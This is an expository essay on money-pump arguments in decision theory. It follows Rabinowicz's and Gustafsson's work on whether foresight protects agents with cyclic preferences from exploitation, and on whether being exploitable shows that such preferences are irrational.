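# Wlodek Rabinowicz and Johan Gustafsson on money-pump arguments for rational preferences

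## Cyclic preferences and the escape by foresight

In decision theory, the study of how a rational agent chooses, a money-pump argument is an argument that preferences with a certain structure are irrational because, in some possible situation, people who have them would pay for something they could have kept for free. The standard example is a cycle, in which someone prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. Philosophers have also used money-pump arguments to defend the axioms of expected utility theory, on which a rational agent ranks risky prospects by multiplying the utility of each outcome by its probability and adding the results.

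A natural reply is that anyone who foresees such a scheme will refuse to take part. Wlodek Rabinowicz and Johan Gustafsson have both worked on whether that reply succeeds. Rabinowicz became professor of practical philosophy at Lund University in Sweden in 1995 and emeritus in 2014, according to Rabinowicz's curriculum vitae (2021). Gustafsson was a senior lecturer at the University of York before accepting a chair at the University of Texas at Austin from 2025–26, according to the philosophy blog Leiter Reports (*Gustafsson from York to Texas*, 2025).

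Rabinowicz (1995) accepted the reply in *To Have One's Cake and Eat It, Too*, a wider study of agents who violate expected utility theory. He withdrew his acceptance in *Money Pump with Foresight* (2000), having found a pump that works on an agent who foresees every offer. *A centipede for intransitive preferrers* (Rabinowicz 2001) added another problem in which foresight leads such an agent to defeat her own ends. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz 2020) gave a pump that rests on weaker assumptions. Gustafsson's short book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) extended the method from cycles to the axioms of expected utility theory.

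### The dean and the three contracts

Donald Davidson, J. C. C. McKinsey and Patrick Suppes published the first money-pump example in 1955 and credited it to Norman Dalkey. In Gustafsson's retelling, a candidate in a dean's office has been offered a full professorship at $5,000 (contract A). The other contracts available are an associate professorship at $5,500 (contract B) and an assistant professorship at $6,000 (contract C). She prefers A to B and B to C, because each time the higher rank matters more to her than the slightly lower pay. But she prefers C to A, because the difference in pay between them is large enough to outweigh the difference in rank.

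The dean expects a bribe for each change of contract. The candidate pays $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. She now holds the contract she started with and is $60 poorer. She still prefers C to A, so the dean can offer her the same swaps again.

Cyclic preferences like hers can easily arise when someone compares options two at a time and in several respects, as Rabinowicz points out. Suppose an agent judges three options on three criteria and prefers whichever of two options wins on more of them. If the first criterion ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, then A beats B on two criteria out of three, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Small differences can also produce cycles. Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and in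 those cases prefers less sugar for her health. She can taste the difference between one lump and three, and prefers three because she likes sweet coffee. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) cites experimental and theoretical work in economics, going back to Amos Tversky in 1969, which suggests that such preferences exist and may be quite common. The claim that they are irrational therefore needs an argument.

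### The cycle and the souring

Write X ≻ Y for "the agent strictly prefers X to Y". The candidate's preferences are then

A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

To turn the cycle into a loss, the exploiter needs something the agent will pay. Let A⁻ be a *souring* of A: an option just like A except that it is certainly worse in one respect she cares about, such as costing a little money. If the cost is small enough, she prefers A to A⁻ but still prefers A⁻ to B. And since she prefers C to A, she presumably also prefers C to A with a cost attached. This gives the full set of preferences in the joint paper:

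C ≻ A⁻ ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A ≻ A⁻.

The agent holds these preferences throughout, so nothing in what follows depends on a change of mind.

Gustafsson argues that she cannot escape by refusing to pay for anything. He relies on a general principle that if someone strictly prefers X to Y, she also prefers some souring of X (a version she likes less than X) to Y. The principle looks doubtful for someone who cares only about things that come in indivisible units, so for that case Gustafsson has a weaker version in which she accepts a small risk of a loss instead of a certain one. Losing money is not irrational for someone who does not prefer to have more of it, so the exploiter would have to take something else that she values.

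In his 2000 paper, Rabinowicz writes the cycle the other way round, as x ≺ y ≺ z ≺ x, and charges a fee ε on every trade, so the agent ends up with x − 3ε. In their joint paper, Rabinowicz and Gustafsson charge only for the last trade, since one payment for something the agent could have had for nothing is enough to make the point.

### The Standard Money Pump

The agent starts with A. The exploiter plans to offer her three trades, making each later offer only if she accepted the one before.

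| Node | Offer | If she accepts | If she turns it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C in exchange for A | She holds C and goes on to node 2 | She keeps A and the offers end |
| 2 | B in exchange for C | She holds B and goes on to node 3 | She keeps C and the offers end |
| 3 | A⁻ in exchange for B | She ends with A⁻ | She ends with B |

What she does depends on how she approaches a series of choices. A *myopic* chooser treats each choice as if it were her only one. She prefers C to A, so she takes the first trade; B to C, so she takes the second; and A⁻ to B, so she takes the third. She has now paid to get back A, which she could have kept by refusing the first trade.

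Making a plan does not by itself help her. Gustafsson considers a *naive* chooser, who surveys every outcome she could reach, picks one worth having, and pursues it without asking whether she would later leave the path. With cyclic preferences she has no top choice, because for each outcome there is another she prefers. A more lenient rule excludes an option only if she prefers some rival both to that option and to everything she ranks below it. This rule excludes A⁻, because she prefers A both to A⁻ and to B, the only outcome she ranks below A⁻. A, B and C remain permissible. Suppose she aims for B. After two trades she reaches node 3 holding B. She can no longer get A, so the rule no longer excludes A⁻, and she prefers A⁻ to B. She therefore pays after all, since her plan did not take into account what she would choose at node 3.

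### Why the agent must know the whole scheme

The Stanford Encyclopedia tells the story with computers instead of contracts. Alex has cyclic preferences over three types of computer, owns one of them, and has $100 to spend. After three trades at a dollar each, he has the type of computer he started with and $97. The story specifies that Alex does not anticipate the offers, which is a serious weakness if it is supposed to show that he is irrational.

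People often lose out to the better informed without any fault in their reasoning. Someone who sells a painting cheaply to the only person who knows who painted it has been unlucky, or perhaps wronged, but her preferences may be perfectly rational. Rabinowicz concludes that an argument of this type must show that the agent's preferences lead to her disadvantage by her own standards and on the information she has. The agent must therefore know at least as much as the exploiter, including the exploiter's plan if there is a definite one. Gustafsson builds the same condition into the definition of a money-pump argument, in which the agent pays for what she could have kept for free even though she knew in advance what decision problem she faced.

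The condition covers the agent's knowledge of her own preferences as well as the list of offers. Rabinowicz (2014), in *Safeguards of a Disunified Mind*, notes that a bookmaker who designs bets to exploit a person's degrees of belief must know those degrees of belief, so the person must know them too, and that this self-knowledge is not trivial. By the same reasoning, an exploiter who arranges trades to fit a cycle of preferences knows the cycle, so the agent must also know it. The fair test case is therefore an agent who knows the offers, their order and her own preferences.

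Once she knows all that, the objection from foresight is hard to avoid. The philosopher Frederic Schick argued in 1986 that a person who sees what is in store for him may well reject an offer and stop the pump. "He need not act as if he wore blinders," Schick wrote. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz use "foresight" to mean both knowing what is coming and being prudent enough to act on that knowledge.

### Solving the pump backwards

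*Backward induction* is a precise way of acting on that knowledge. The agent begins with the last choice she might face, works out what she would do there, and uses this prediction to decide what to do one step earlier, and so on back to the present. We call an agent who follows this procedure a *sophisticated* chooser. The procedure applies to the Standard Money Pump as follows.

At node 3 she would hold B and be offered A⁻ in exchange. This would be the last offer, so only her preference between the two matters. She prefers A⁻ to B, so she would accept.

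At node 2 she would hold C, and the exploiter would offer her B. But she knows that if she took B, she would trade it for A⁻ at the next step. Her real choice at node 2 is therefore between C and A⁻. She prefers C, so she would turn the offer down, even though she prefers B to C when she considers that pair alone.

At node 1 she holds A and the exploiter offers her C. She has just worked out that she would refuse to trade C away, so she knows she would keep it. She prefers C to A, so she accepts.

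So she trades once, stops at C, and pays nothing. The exploiter has given her something she prefers to what she had.

The result does not depend on the exact place of A⁻ in her preferences. Rabinowicz also checked the less natural case where, in the joint paper's notation, she prefers A⁻ to C. She would then accept at both later nodes, foresee that the first trade leads to A⁻, and refuse it because she prefers A to A⁻. She again keeps A without paying. The general reason holds for cycles of any length and any number of rounds of trading. A sophisticated chooser correctly predicts where the first trade will lead and makes it only if she prefers that final outcome to what she already has, and nobody who already has A prefers to pay and end up with A again.

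This reasoning rests on two assumptions. The first, which Gustafsson calls *Decision-Tree Separability*, is that her choice at a node depends only on what she can still reach from there. At node 3, for example, the fact that she once could have kept A is no reason to turn down A⁻. The second is that she trusts herself to choose rationally later on. Critics of backward induction object that this trust is misplaced at nodes she could reach only by having already chosen irrationally. Rabinowicz answered in 2000 that this objection does not undermine the reasoning in a pump this short. Node 3 is the only such node, and what is rational there does not depend on any prediction about the future. At nodes 1 and 2, she has made no irrational choices that would make her doubt herself.

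Edward McClennen defended a different way of using foresight. A *resolute* chooser adopts a plan and then acts on it, even where she would have chosen otherwise without it. In the Standard Money Pump, she might plan to trade A for C, then C for B, and then stop. At node 3 she therefore turns down A⁻. She ends with B, which a sophisticated chooser cannot reach, and she too pays nothing. But this requires her either to give up Decision-Tree Separability or to let the plan change her preferences, and it is disputable whether a rational agent can do either.

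### The agreement of the 1990s

McClennen thought resoluteness the better policy, but agreed in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990) that sophistication is enough to stop the pump. On this view, only myopic choosers are in danger. Rabinowicz reached the same verdict in a 1995 paper, using a version of the backward induction that corrected some small mistakes in McClennen's. The paper was mainly about the conflict between the two policies, and Rabinowicz proposed a compromise called wise choice, which combines foresight with whatever ability the agent has to stick to a plan. In Rabinowicz's judgement, the old claim that anyone with cyclic preferences is open to exploitation had become quite unpopular by the end of the decade.

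Foresight had never looked like a defence against every charge of this type, though. In *Om Seidenfelds kritik av sofistikerade brott mot oberoendeaxiomet*, a Swedish article about the independence axiom of expected utility theory, Rabinowicz (1995) worked through a case in which a sophisticated chooser does pay. The agent prefers a sure million dollars to a 10/11 chance of five million, but prefers a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. Both preferences are common, and together they violate the axiom. Her favourite plan is to wait for an event with a probability of 11% and, if it happens, take the gamble on five million, which gives her a 10% chance of winning overall. She foresees, however, that if the event happened she would take the sure million instead. So she pays a small sum now to have the later choice removed, and ends up with the same prospects as under her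 favourite plan, minus the fee.

Rabinowicz suggested that such an agent could reply that the cheaper plan was never really open to her, since she would not have carried it out, and that there is no point in regretting an option one did not have. That answer is reasonable as far as it goes, but accepting it means also accepting that an agent can foresee everything and still pay, because she does not trust her later self. This raises the question of whether an exploiter could get someone with cyclic preferences to pay in the same way.

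In the Standard Money Pump, the agent can escape by refusing any offer, which ends the trading, and if she refuses at node 1 she keeps A. But an exploiter need not use this series of offers. If some other series, equally well known to her in advance, would make even a sophisticated chooser pay, foresight will not protect her, and we have to decide whether her loss shows that she is irrational. Rabinowicz, unlike McClennen, thought from early on that an agent might be exploitable without being irrational. Another question is how much such a pump could establish. Few people would defend cyclic preferences, but many have pairs of options that they can neither rank nor regard as equally good. Showing with a money pump that they are irrational too would be a far more ambitious result.

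## Money pumps that foresight does not stop

In the autumn of 1997, Rabinowicz found that a small change to the Standard Money Pump makes it work on a sophisticated chooser. In the version he published in 2000, if the agent turns down an offer, the exploiter makes it again at the next stage. The agent knows from the start that there are three stages. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz call this version the *Money Pump with Repeated Offers* in their joint paper.

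### The persistent exploiter

The exploiter's offer depends only on what she holds. He offers C if she holds A, B if she holds C, and A⁻ if she holds B. Her final holding therefore depends only on how many of the three offers she accepts. She ends up with A if she accepts none, C if she accepts one, B if she accepts two, and A⁻ if she accepts all three.

We again start from the last stage. At stage 3 she would accept whatever the exploiter offered, because she would prefer it to what she held and no more offers would follow.

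If she accepted the first offer, she holds C at stage 2. Taking B now would lead to A⁻, since she would make the last trade too. Turning B down would still leave her with B in the end, since she would accept it at stage 3. She prefers A⁻ to B, so she accepts. If she turned the first offer down, she still holds A at stage 2. Taking C now would lead to B, and turning it down would lead to C. She prefers B to C, so she accepts here as well.

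At stage 1, accepting leads to A⁻ and declining leads to B. She prefers A⁻ to B, so she accepts, makes all three trades, and pays to get back what she started with. She could have kept A for free by declining all three offers, but she knows that she would not decline them all.

Foresight does not stop the pump here because refusing an offer no longer ends the trading. An agent who refuses makes one fewer trade in total and ends up one step further back in the cycle, with something she likes less. Rabinowicz proved that this result holds for cycles of any length and any number of rounds. Suppose that m offers remain after the present one and that she will accept them all. If she accepts now, she will make m + 1 more trades, and if she refuses, she will make m. The extra trade takes her to an option she prefers, so she accepts. Since she accepts the last offer, the same reasoning shows that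 she accepts every earlier one. The proof assumes only that the fees are never large enough to reverse one of her preferences.

It also makes no difference how she would choose if offered the whole cycle at once, because each choice in the pump comes down to two outcomes. The pump therefore works both for cycles that Rabinowicz calls *benign*, where the agent could still choose rationally from the full set of options, and for those he calls *vicious*, where she could not.

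### Trust after a mistake

This pump is open to the objection about trust that the economist Ken Binmore and other critics have raised against backward induction, because the reasoning covers positions that the agent could reach only by choosing irrationally. If she still holds A at stage 2, she has evidence that she is not fully rational, since backward induction implies that a rational agent would have accepted the first offer. She may then reasonably doubt that she would choose rationally at stage 3, and unless she can predict that choice, she cannot work out what to do at stage 2. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz add that the people analysing her problem have a similar reason for doubt, since irrational actions might become a bad habit.

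Gustafsson shows how such doubts can stop the pump. Suppose she expects that if she accepts the first offer, she will turn down the other two and end up with C, and that if she refuses it, she will accept the other two and end up with B. Since she prefers B to C, she should refuse the first offer, and she then gets B without paying anything.

It seems perverse for the agent to expect to keep C at the last stage when she prefers B to C. But given her predictions, accepting the first offer is irrational, so she predicts mistakes only after an earlier mistake. To rule out these predictions, we would have to say that a rational agent must trust her later rationality even after she has chosen irrationally, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

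Rabinowicz's partial answer in 2000 was that if a pump is short, an agent who starts out firmly convinced of her own rationality can explain away past errors as isolated mistakes. The philosopher Tom Dougherty replied in *A Deluxe Money Pump* that this does not cover everyone. One mistake might be enough to shake a weak conviction. Someone who has turned down two offers in a row might also conclude that she is disposed to choose irrationally, because two isolated mistakes would be quite a coincidence.

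Dougherty also said Rabinowicz was mistaken to say that only the last choice comes after a violation of backward induction. Rabinowicz made that remark in the 2000 paper about the standard pump, and it is true there. But Dougherty is right that it is false of the pump with repeated offers, which needs a better defence.

### BI-terminating problems

Rabinowicz had already identified a class of problems that avoid the objection. In *Grappling With the Centipede* (1998), he defended backward induction for what he called BI-terminating games. A decision problem is *BI-terminating* when backward induction tells the agent, at every node, to make a move that ends the problem. The centipede is a game in which players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let it continue. In *Backwards induction in the centipede game* (1999), Broome and Rabinowicz concluded that the backward-induction argument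 is valid for this game and that the game will end at the first move.

The Standard Money Pump and the pump with repeated offers are not BI-terminating. In both, an agent who uses backward induction accepts the first offer, and another offer follows. Rabinowicz's 2001 centipede is BI-terminating, but its agent only misses out on a gain. She starts with A. The exploiter offers B for A, then C for B, then A⁺ for C, where A⁺ is A plus a little money and she still prefers C to A⁺. Any refusal ends the offers. Each trade would give her something she likes less than what she holds, so by backward induction she would refuse every offer. She therefore refuses the first and keeps A, although accepting all three would have given her A⁺.

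In 2014, Rabinowicz wrote that forgoing a sure benefit is "just as bad, one might say" as accepting a sure loss. But when an agent forgoes a benefit, nobody profits at her expense. In 2001, Rabinowicz held that taking money from someone with cyclic preferences would require a problem that is not BI-terminating, and he said much the same in 2014. His 2020 paper with Gustafsson shows that he was mistaken and that an exploiter does not need such a problem.

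### The Upfront Money Pump

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz reversed the centipede by replacing the gain that the agent misses at the end with a cost that she accepts at the beginning, and by making acceptances, rather than refusals, final. She starts with A, and the exploiter makes her at most three offers.

| Node | Offer | If she accepts | If she turns it down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A⁻ in exchange for A | She ends with A⁻ | She keeps A and goes on to node 2 |
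| 2 | B in exchange for A | She ends with B | She keeps A and goes on to node 3 |
| 3 | C in exchange for A | She ends with C | She ends with A |

At node 3 she would take C, because she prefers C to A. At node 2 she is therefore choosing between B and C, and she would take B. At node 1 she is therefore choosing between A⁻ and B. She prefers A⁻, so she accepts the first offer and pays to keep A, which she already had.

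The same design works for longer cycles. If she starts with X₁ and her preferences run from X₁ through Xₙ and back to X₁, the exploiter first lets her pay a little to keep X₁ and end the offers. If she refuses, he offers X₂, then X₃, and so on up to Xₙ.

The pump is BI-terminating because accepting is the backward-induction choice at every node and always ends the problem. This allows a proof from a weaker assumption. A node is *rationally reachable* if she can get there without making an irrational choice. We assume only that at rationally reachable nodes she remains rational and still trusts herself to be rational at the other rationally reachable nodes. The proof doesn't depend on how she would think or act after an irrational choice.

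The proof is by contradiction and has two steps.

1. Suppose that all three nodes are rationally reachable. Then she would take C at node 3, and at node 2 she would know this. Turning down B would therefore get her C, which she likes less, so turning down B is irrational. But she can reach node 3 only by turning down B, so node 3 is not rationally reachable after all. It follows that at least one of the refusals, at node 1 or at node 2, is irrational.
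2. Now suppose that nodes 1 and 2 are rationally reachable, which means that she can rationally refuse A⁻ at node 1. By the first step, the irrational refusal must then be the one at node 2, so she would take B there, and at node 1 she would know this. Turning down A⁻ would therefore get her B, which she likes less than A⁻. So turning down A⁻ is irrational, which contradicts the supposition.

She therefore cannot rationally refuse the first offer. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz argue that this need not leave her without a rational choice. If she expects that she would take B at node 2, as she well might, then accepting A⁻ is obviously rational.

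The trick that stopped the earlier pump does not work here. Suppose she predicts that after turning down A⁻ she would perversely turn down B and C as well, and so keep A. Turning down A⁻ would then be the better choice and therefore rational, so node 2 would be rationally reachable. Turning down B there would be rational too, if she expected to keep A, so node 3 would be rationally reachable. By the assumption, she would then choose rationally at node 3 and take C, so the prediction is false. In the pump with repeated offers, the predicted mistakes came only after a move that the predictions made irrational. The weaker assumption does not rule out such mistakes, which is why Gustafsson and Rabinowicz found no similar proof for the older pump.

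### A million dollars in one transaction

The loss in the Upfront Money Pump can be tiny, but the exploiter can make it very large if small price differences don't change the agent's preferences. This condition holds if, whenever she prefers X to Y in the cycle, she still prefers X when it costs one cent more than Y, whatever Y costs.

In the *Ruinous Upfront Money Pump*, the exploiter first offers the agent A for $1,000,000.02. If she refuses, he offers B for $1,000,000.01, then C for $1,000,000.00, then A for $999,999.99, and so on down to C for one cent. Each acceptance is final. If she refused every offer, she would keep A for free.

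At the last node she would pay a cent for C, because she prefers C to A. One step earlier she would pay two cents for B instead, and one step before that she would pay three cents for A. The same reasoning continues through more than a hundred million possible offers, and at the first node she makes her only trade, paying over a million dollars for the A she already has. This problem is also BI-terminating, so the same weak assumption about her rationality is enough. But the assumption about her preferences is much stronger than before, since she must keep them even when facing the loss of a fortune. Gustafsson's main argument does not need this stronger assumption, because one small payment is enough there.

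### Pumps without backward induction

Dougherty and the philosopher John Cantwell avoided the dispute about backward induction by designing pumps that do not depend on it. In Dougherty's version, the agent starts with a pint each of vanilla, strawberry and chocolate ice cream, and her preferences between flavours are cyclic. She can trade vanilla and a little money for strawberry, then strawberry for chocolate, then chocolate for vanilla. Each trade gives her a flavour she prefers, whether or not she makes the other two. If she makes all three, she ends up with the same three pints and less money.

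The pump works only if the goods come in separate units and her preferences between flavours stay the same however much she has. Dougherty admits that it does not work against someone whose preferences are cyclic over single pints but not once she has two. The pump also requires that no choice causally influences later ones. Dougherty thought it was enough to assume that her choices do not change her preferences and that she chooses only on the basis of those preferences. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz disagree. An earlier choice could damage her rationality, and she might then turn down a trade precisely because she prefers to accept it.

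Cantwell's pump begins by offering the agent a choice between three pairs: A⁻ or B, B⁻ or C, and C⁻ or A. Given her preferences, she would take the soured option from any pair. Whichever pair she picks, she pays for something she could have had for free by picking another pair and taking the unsoured option. But she need not have started with the thing she pays for. If she starts with A and ends with C⁻, she has something she prefers to A, and the exploiter may have given up more than he gained. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore do not count this as a clear case of exploitation.

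### The self-regulating agent

In 2017, the philosopher Arif Ahmed proposed that someone with cyclic preferences could escape even the Upfront Money Pump by being *self-regulating*. A self-regulating agent avoids, when she can, any option that may lead to an outcome she would not have chosen if offered all the available outcomes at once. Under the lenient rule for choosing from a cycle, she would never choose A⁻ when A, B and C are also available, so she turns down the first offer.

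Gustafsson answers that the proof by contradiction also applies to her and shows that her refusal is irrational. Ahmed had replied that even an irrational agent of this type keeps her money, but Gustafsson considers this irrelevant, because the question is whether her preferences are rational. Ahmed also suggested a principle, for choosing in light of one's later choices, that would support her refusal. Gustafsson thinks this principle basically restates self-regulation, and so assumes what Ahmed needs to show.

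Gustafsson also designed a pump for this agent. Let A⁻⁻ be A soured twice, and likewise for B and C, with each souring small enough that she still prefers A⁻⁻ to B, B⁻⁻ to C, and C⁻⁻ to A. She starts with a gamble G that gives her A, B or C with equal probability. The exploiter offers to replace it with G⁻, the same gamble with each prize soured once. If she refuses, she plays G, and the exploiter then offers to swap her prize for a twice-soured option that she prefers to it. She would accept, so refusing amounts to choosing a gamble H that gives her A⁻⁻, B⁻⁻ or C⁻⁻ with equal probability.

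| Gamble | Probability 1/3 | Probability 1/3 | Probability 1/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| G, which she starts with | A | B | C |
| G⁻, if she accepts the first offer | A⁻ | B⁻ | C⁻ |
| H, if she turns it down | C⁻⁻ | A⁻⁻ | B⁻⁻ |

G⁻ and H give her the same chances of A, B and C, but H costs more, so she prefers G⁻. She would choose neither if she could simply choose G, but she foresees that she will end up with one of them. Self-regulation forbids such outcomes only where she can avoid them, so it does not stop her from paying for G⁻.

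This relies on comparing the gambles by the probability of each prize. Someone with these preferences could also compare them column by column, and H would then look better than G, since she prefers C⁻⁻ to A, A⁻⁻ to B, and B⁻⁻ to C. Gustafsson points out that if rationality requires both ways of comparing, they rule out her preferences without any money pump.

In a note to their joint paper, Gustafsson and Rabinowicz say they will not discuss whether vulnerability to exploitation shows any irrationality in the agent, and in particular whether money pumps show that cyclic preferences are irrational, because a proper discussion "would require another paper". In 2000, Rabinowicz had already expressed doubts about the inference from exploitability to irrationality, and Gustafsson defended it in his 2022 book.

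## Whether exploitability proves irrationality

The traditional case against cyclic preferences claims that an exploiter can take money from anyone who has them, and that this makes the preferences irrational. Rabinowicz separated these two claims in 2000. He accepted the first, since his pump with repeated offers works even on an agent with foresight, but he denied that it settles whether the preferences are irrational. If they are, he concluded, we have to show it in some other way.

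### Grounds and consequences

Preferences and beliefs guide action, so it makes sense to judge them by their consequences, but we can also ask whether a person has good grounds for them. Rabinowicz holds that a full assessment has to cover both, and that looking only at consequences would be an implausibly extreme form of pragmatism. If someone can have good grounds for cyclic preferences, the fact that they could cost her money may not be enough to prove them irrational.

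One of his examples comes from the philosopher George Schumm. Three boxes of Christmas tree ornaments each contain a red, a blue and a green ball. The agent prefers some shades of each colour to others, but she cannot see the difference between neighbouring shades.

| Colour | Box with her favourite shade | Box with the middle shade | Box with her least favourite shade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | A | C | B |
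| Blue | B | A | C |
| Green | C | B | A |

Box A is better than box B in red, and the two look the same to her in blue and green. Likewise, B is better than C only in blue, and C is better than A only in green. If she prefers a box that is better in one colour and no worse in the others, she has the cyclic preferences A ≻ B ≻ C ≻ A.

This cycle is harder to dismiss than one that comes from counting criteria, because the agent never has to weigh one colour against another. Still, her grounds are open to question. Gustafsson points out that we can detect a difference in sugar between two cups of coffee indirectly, by comparing both with a third. Similarly, the agent can tell A's red ball from B's but cannot tell C's from B's, so she can infer that A's and C's differ. Whether this gives her a reason to prefer A's depends on whether she cares about the shades themselves or only about how they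 look to her.

The philosopher Isaac Levi thought that cyclic preferences are irrational for a simpler reason. If someone with such preferences had to choose from A, B and C together, she would prefer another option to whichever one she chose. Rabinowicz replies that to prefer X to Y is to regard only X as worth choosing when X and Y are the only options. It does not follow that X or Y is unworthy of choice in a larger set. A cycle can therefore be benign, with at least one option worth choosing from the whole set.

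People crossing a lawn can produce a benign cycle. Each crossing saves someone a little time and does no visible damage, so one more always seems better. But after enough crossings, the grass looks so bad that it would have been better if nobody had crossed. Someone choosing the number of crossings might sensibly stop just before the damage outweighs the time saved. In 2014, Rabinowicz added that even someone with a vicious cycle acts rationally at each step of a money pump, because she only has to compare two final outcomes each time.

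### A sure loss with good grounds

Rabinowicz also argued by analogy with beliefs. The principle of *Reflection* requires a person's present probabilities to agree with her expected future ones. If P is her probability now and P′ her probability later, then

P(H | P′(H) = k) = k.

Someone who expects to be brainwashed into doubting H has an excellent reason to violate this principle, because her later doubts will not come from evidence. But Bas van Fraassen showed in 1984 that a bookmaker can arrange a sure loss for anyone who violates it, whatever her reasons.

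Rabinowicz works through an example from David Christensen. Let E be the event that her later probability for H is 1/2. She now gives E a probability of 1/5, and she thinks that if E happens, H has a probability of 3/4. The bookmaker offers her three bets:

1. She pays 1 and gets 5 if E happens.
2. She pays 15 and gets 20 if E happens and H is true. If E does not happen, she gets her 15 back.
3. Later, and only if E has happened, she receives 10 and must pay 20 if H is true.

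Each bet is fair by her probabilities at the time she makes it, because 1/5 of 5 is 1, 3/4 of 20 is 15, and 1/2 of 20 is 10. Together, the bets cost her 1 unit whatever happens.

| | E does not happen | E happens, H is true | E happens, H is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | −1 | +4 | +4 |
| Bet 2 | 0 | +5 | −15 |
| Bet 3 | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Total | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Turning down the first two bets does not help her if the bookmaker will offer the third one anyway. She knows that she would accept it after the brainwashing, and by her present probabilities it would then cost her 5 on average. E has a probability of 1/5, so she already faces an expected loss of 1. If the bookmaker adds a tiny reward for each bet she accepts, she does better by accepting the first two as well. Brian Skyrms first explained how a persistent bookmaker can exploit someone who foresees the bets.

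She therefore accepts a sure loss even though her distrust of her later self is reasonable. Rabinowicz suggested that if we do not call her irrational, we may not be able to call someone with cyclic preferences irrational either. But he admitted that one can resist the analogy. There is a serious difference between the two cases. The bettor loses because she expects her judgement to deteriorate, and she can blame the brainwashing for that. The agent with cyclic preferences expects her preferences to stay as they are, so she has only those preferences to blame for her loss.

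### A self divided over time

Rabinowicz's main argument, which does not rely on the analogy, is that the rationality of a decision depends on what the person believes and values when she makes it. Whether she can control her later decisions is just one of the facts she has to take into account. People differ in how much of this control they have. It tends to be stronger over short periods, and training can improve it. Rabinowicz thinks the ability is desirable, but that people who lack it can still be rational in each decision they make. Sobel (2001), in *Money Pumps*, similarly held that when Rabinowicz's pump ruins an agent, her inability to make resolute choices is a misfortune but not a fault.

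Rabinowicz compares such a person to a couple who share their assets but make decisions separately. Suppose the wife prefers C to A and A to B, while the husband prefers B to C. An exploiter lets the wife swap A for C, then the husband swap C for B, and then the wife pay to swap B for A. The couple have lost money, although neither has cyclic preferences.

The couple can lose even if they both look ahead. Suppose they face the later Upfront Money Pump, with the wife answering the first and third offers and the husband the second. She would take C at the third node, so he would take B at the second. At the first node she therefore has to choose between A⁻ and B, and she pays to keep A. It would be good for them to coordinate better, but Rabinowicz thinks we cannot call either of them irrational for failing to. He sees no essential difference between the couple and one person at different times.

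### Gustafsson's two principles

Gustafsson defends the inference from exploitability to irrationality with two principles. The *Principle of Unexploitability* applies to an agent who prefers X to X⁻, a soured version of it, and knows what decision problem she faces. Suppose that exactly one of her available plans (those she can intentionally follow) amounts to walking away from all the exploiter's offers, and that it would give her X. Then she is irrational if she follows another available plan that gives her X⁻.

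According to the *Principle of Preferential Invulnerability*, if a combination of preferences would force someone to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, then rationality rules out that combination in every situation. Gustafsson's reason is that there is no rational luck, so whether a person is rational cannot depend on whether she happens to meet an exploiter. It therefore doesn't matter to his argument that money pumps are rare, or that cyclic preferences may sometimes have good effects.

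In the Upfront Money Pump, an agent with cyclic preferences can choose rationally at the first node only by accepting A⁻. This violates the Principle of Unexploitability, because she could have kept A by following a plan to refuse every offer. Since her preferences force this violation, the Principle of Preferential Invulnerability implies that they are irrational even if she never meets an exploiter.

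Levi objected that the agent in arguments of this type cannot secure A at the start, because she can predict her later choices but not control them. He compared her loss to a tax, and said that changing her preferences to avoid it would be a case of sour grapes. Rabinowicz replied in 2014 that we can change the example so that she could settle the whole series at the start but never does. Gustafsson accepts that her first choice is rational given her preferences, but he criticizes the structure of those preferences, which he says prevents her from securing A.

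Gustafsson and Rabinowicz therefore agree that each of her choices can be rational. They disagree about whether a rational person could make choices that together lose her something she could have kept for free. The Principle of Unexploitability applies to the whole series of choices, so someone who thinks rationality applies only to each decision separately has reason to reject it. The bettor who expects to be brainwashed is a useful test, since she also knowingly ends up worse off than if she had refused everything. Gustafsson could attribute the irrationality in her case to the beliefs she will have after the brainwashing. Nothing similar happens to the agent with cyclic preferences, so if anything is irrational in her case, it must be her preferences.

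Johanna Thoma raises a related problem in *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) about people whose preferences between gambles violate expected utility theory. If their ends include getting the gamble they most prefer at each moment, they may make choices that lose them money, but we cannot show that these choices are irrational. If they care only about final outcomes, such choices are irrational, but people can avoid making them without changing their preferences between gambles.

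In a later version of the argument, Thoma contrasts doing well by one's preferences among the prospects open now with doing so among those open at the start. Gustafsson replies that we can require both, because they never conflict for someone who follows expected utility theory. If someone's preferences make the two conflict, he concludes that she is irrational. But we could instead give up one of the requirements, and anyone who accepts Rabinowicz's local view would give up the one about prospects open at the start.

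### The couple and the time-slices

Brian Hedden defends people who lose money over time by comparing them to the players in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each player does what is best for herself given what the other does, and both end up worse off than if they had cooperated, but neither is irrational for that. Gustafsson replies that the dilemma arises only because the players have different preferences. In his money pumps, all of the agent's *time-slices* (the agent as she is at each moment) have the same preferences. They also act one after another, each knowing what the earlier ones chose, so he expects that they can coordinate.

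Gustafsson is replying to Hedden, but we can also try his reply on Rabinowicz's couple, who lose money because they disagree about B and C. If the wife alone answered all three offers in the Upfront Money Pump, she would wait for C and pay nothing. If the husband alone answered them, and he preferred B to C and C to A, he would take B and pay nothing. The agent with cyclic preferences answers every offer herself and still pays, so a disagreement like the couple's cannot explain her loss.

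But having the same preferences does not guarantee coordination. Two people with the same cyclic preferences who take turns answering the offers will also pay for A⁻, although each chooses rationally given what the other will do. Gustafsson's reply therefore supports his claim that the loss comes from the structure of the preferences. To show that this structure is irrational, he still needs the Principle of Unexploitability.

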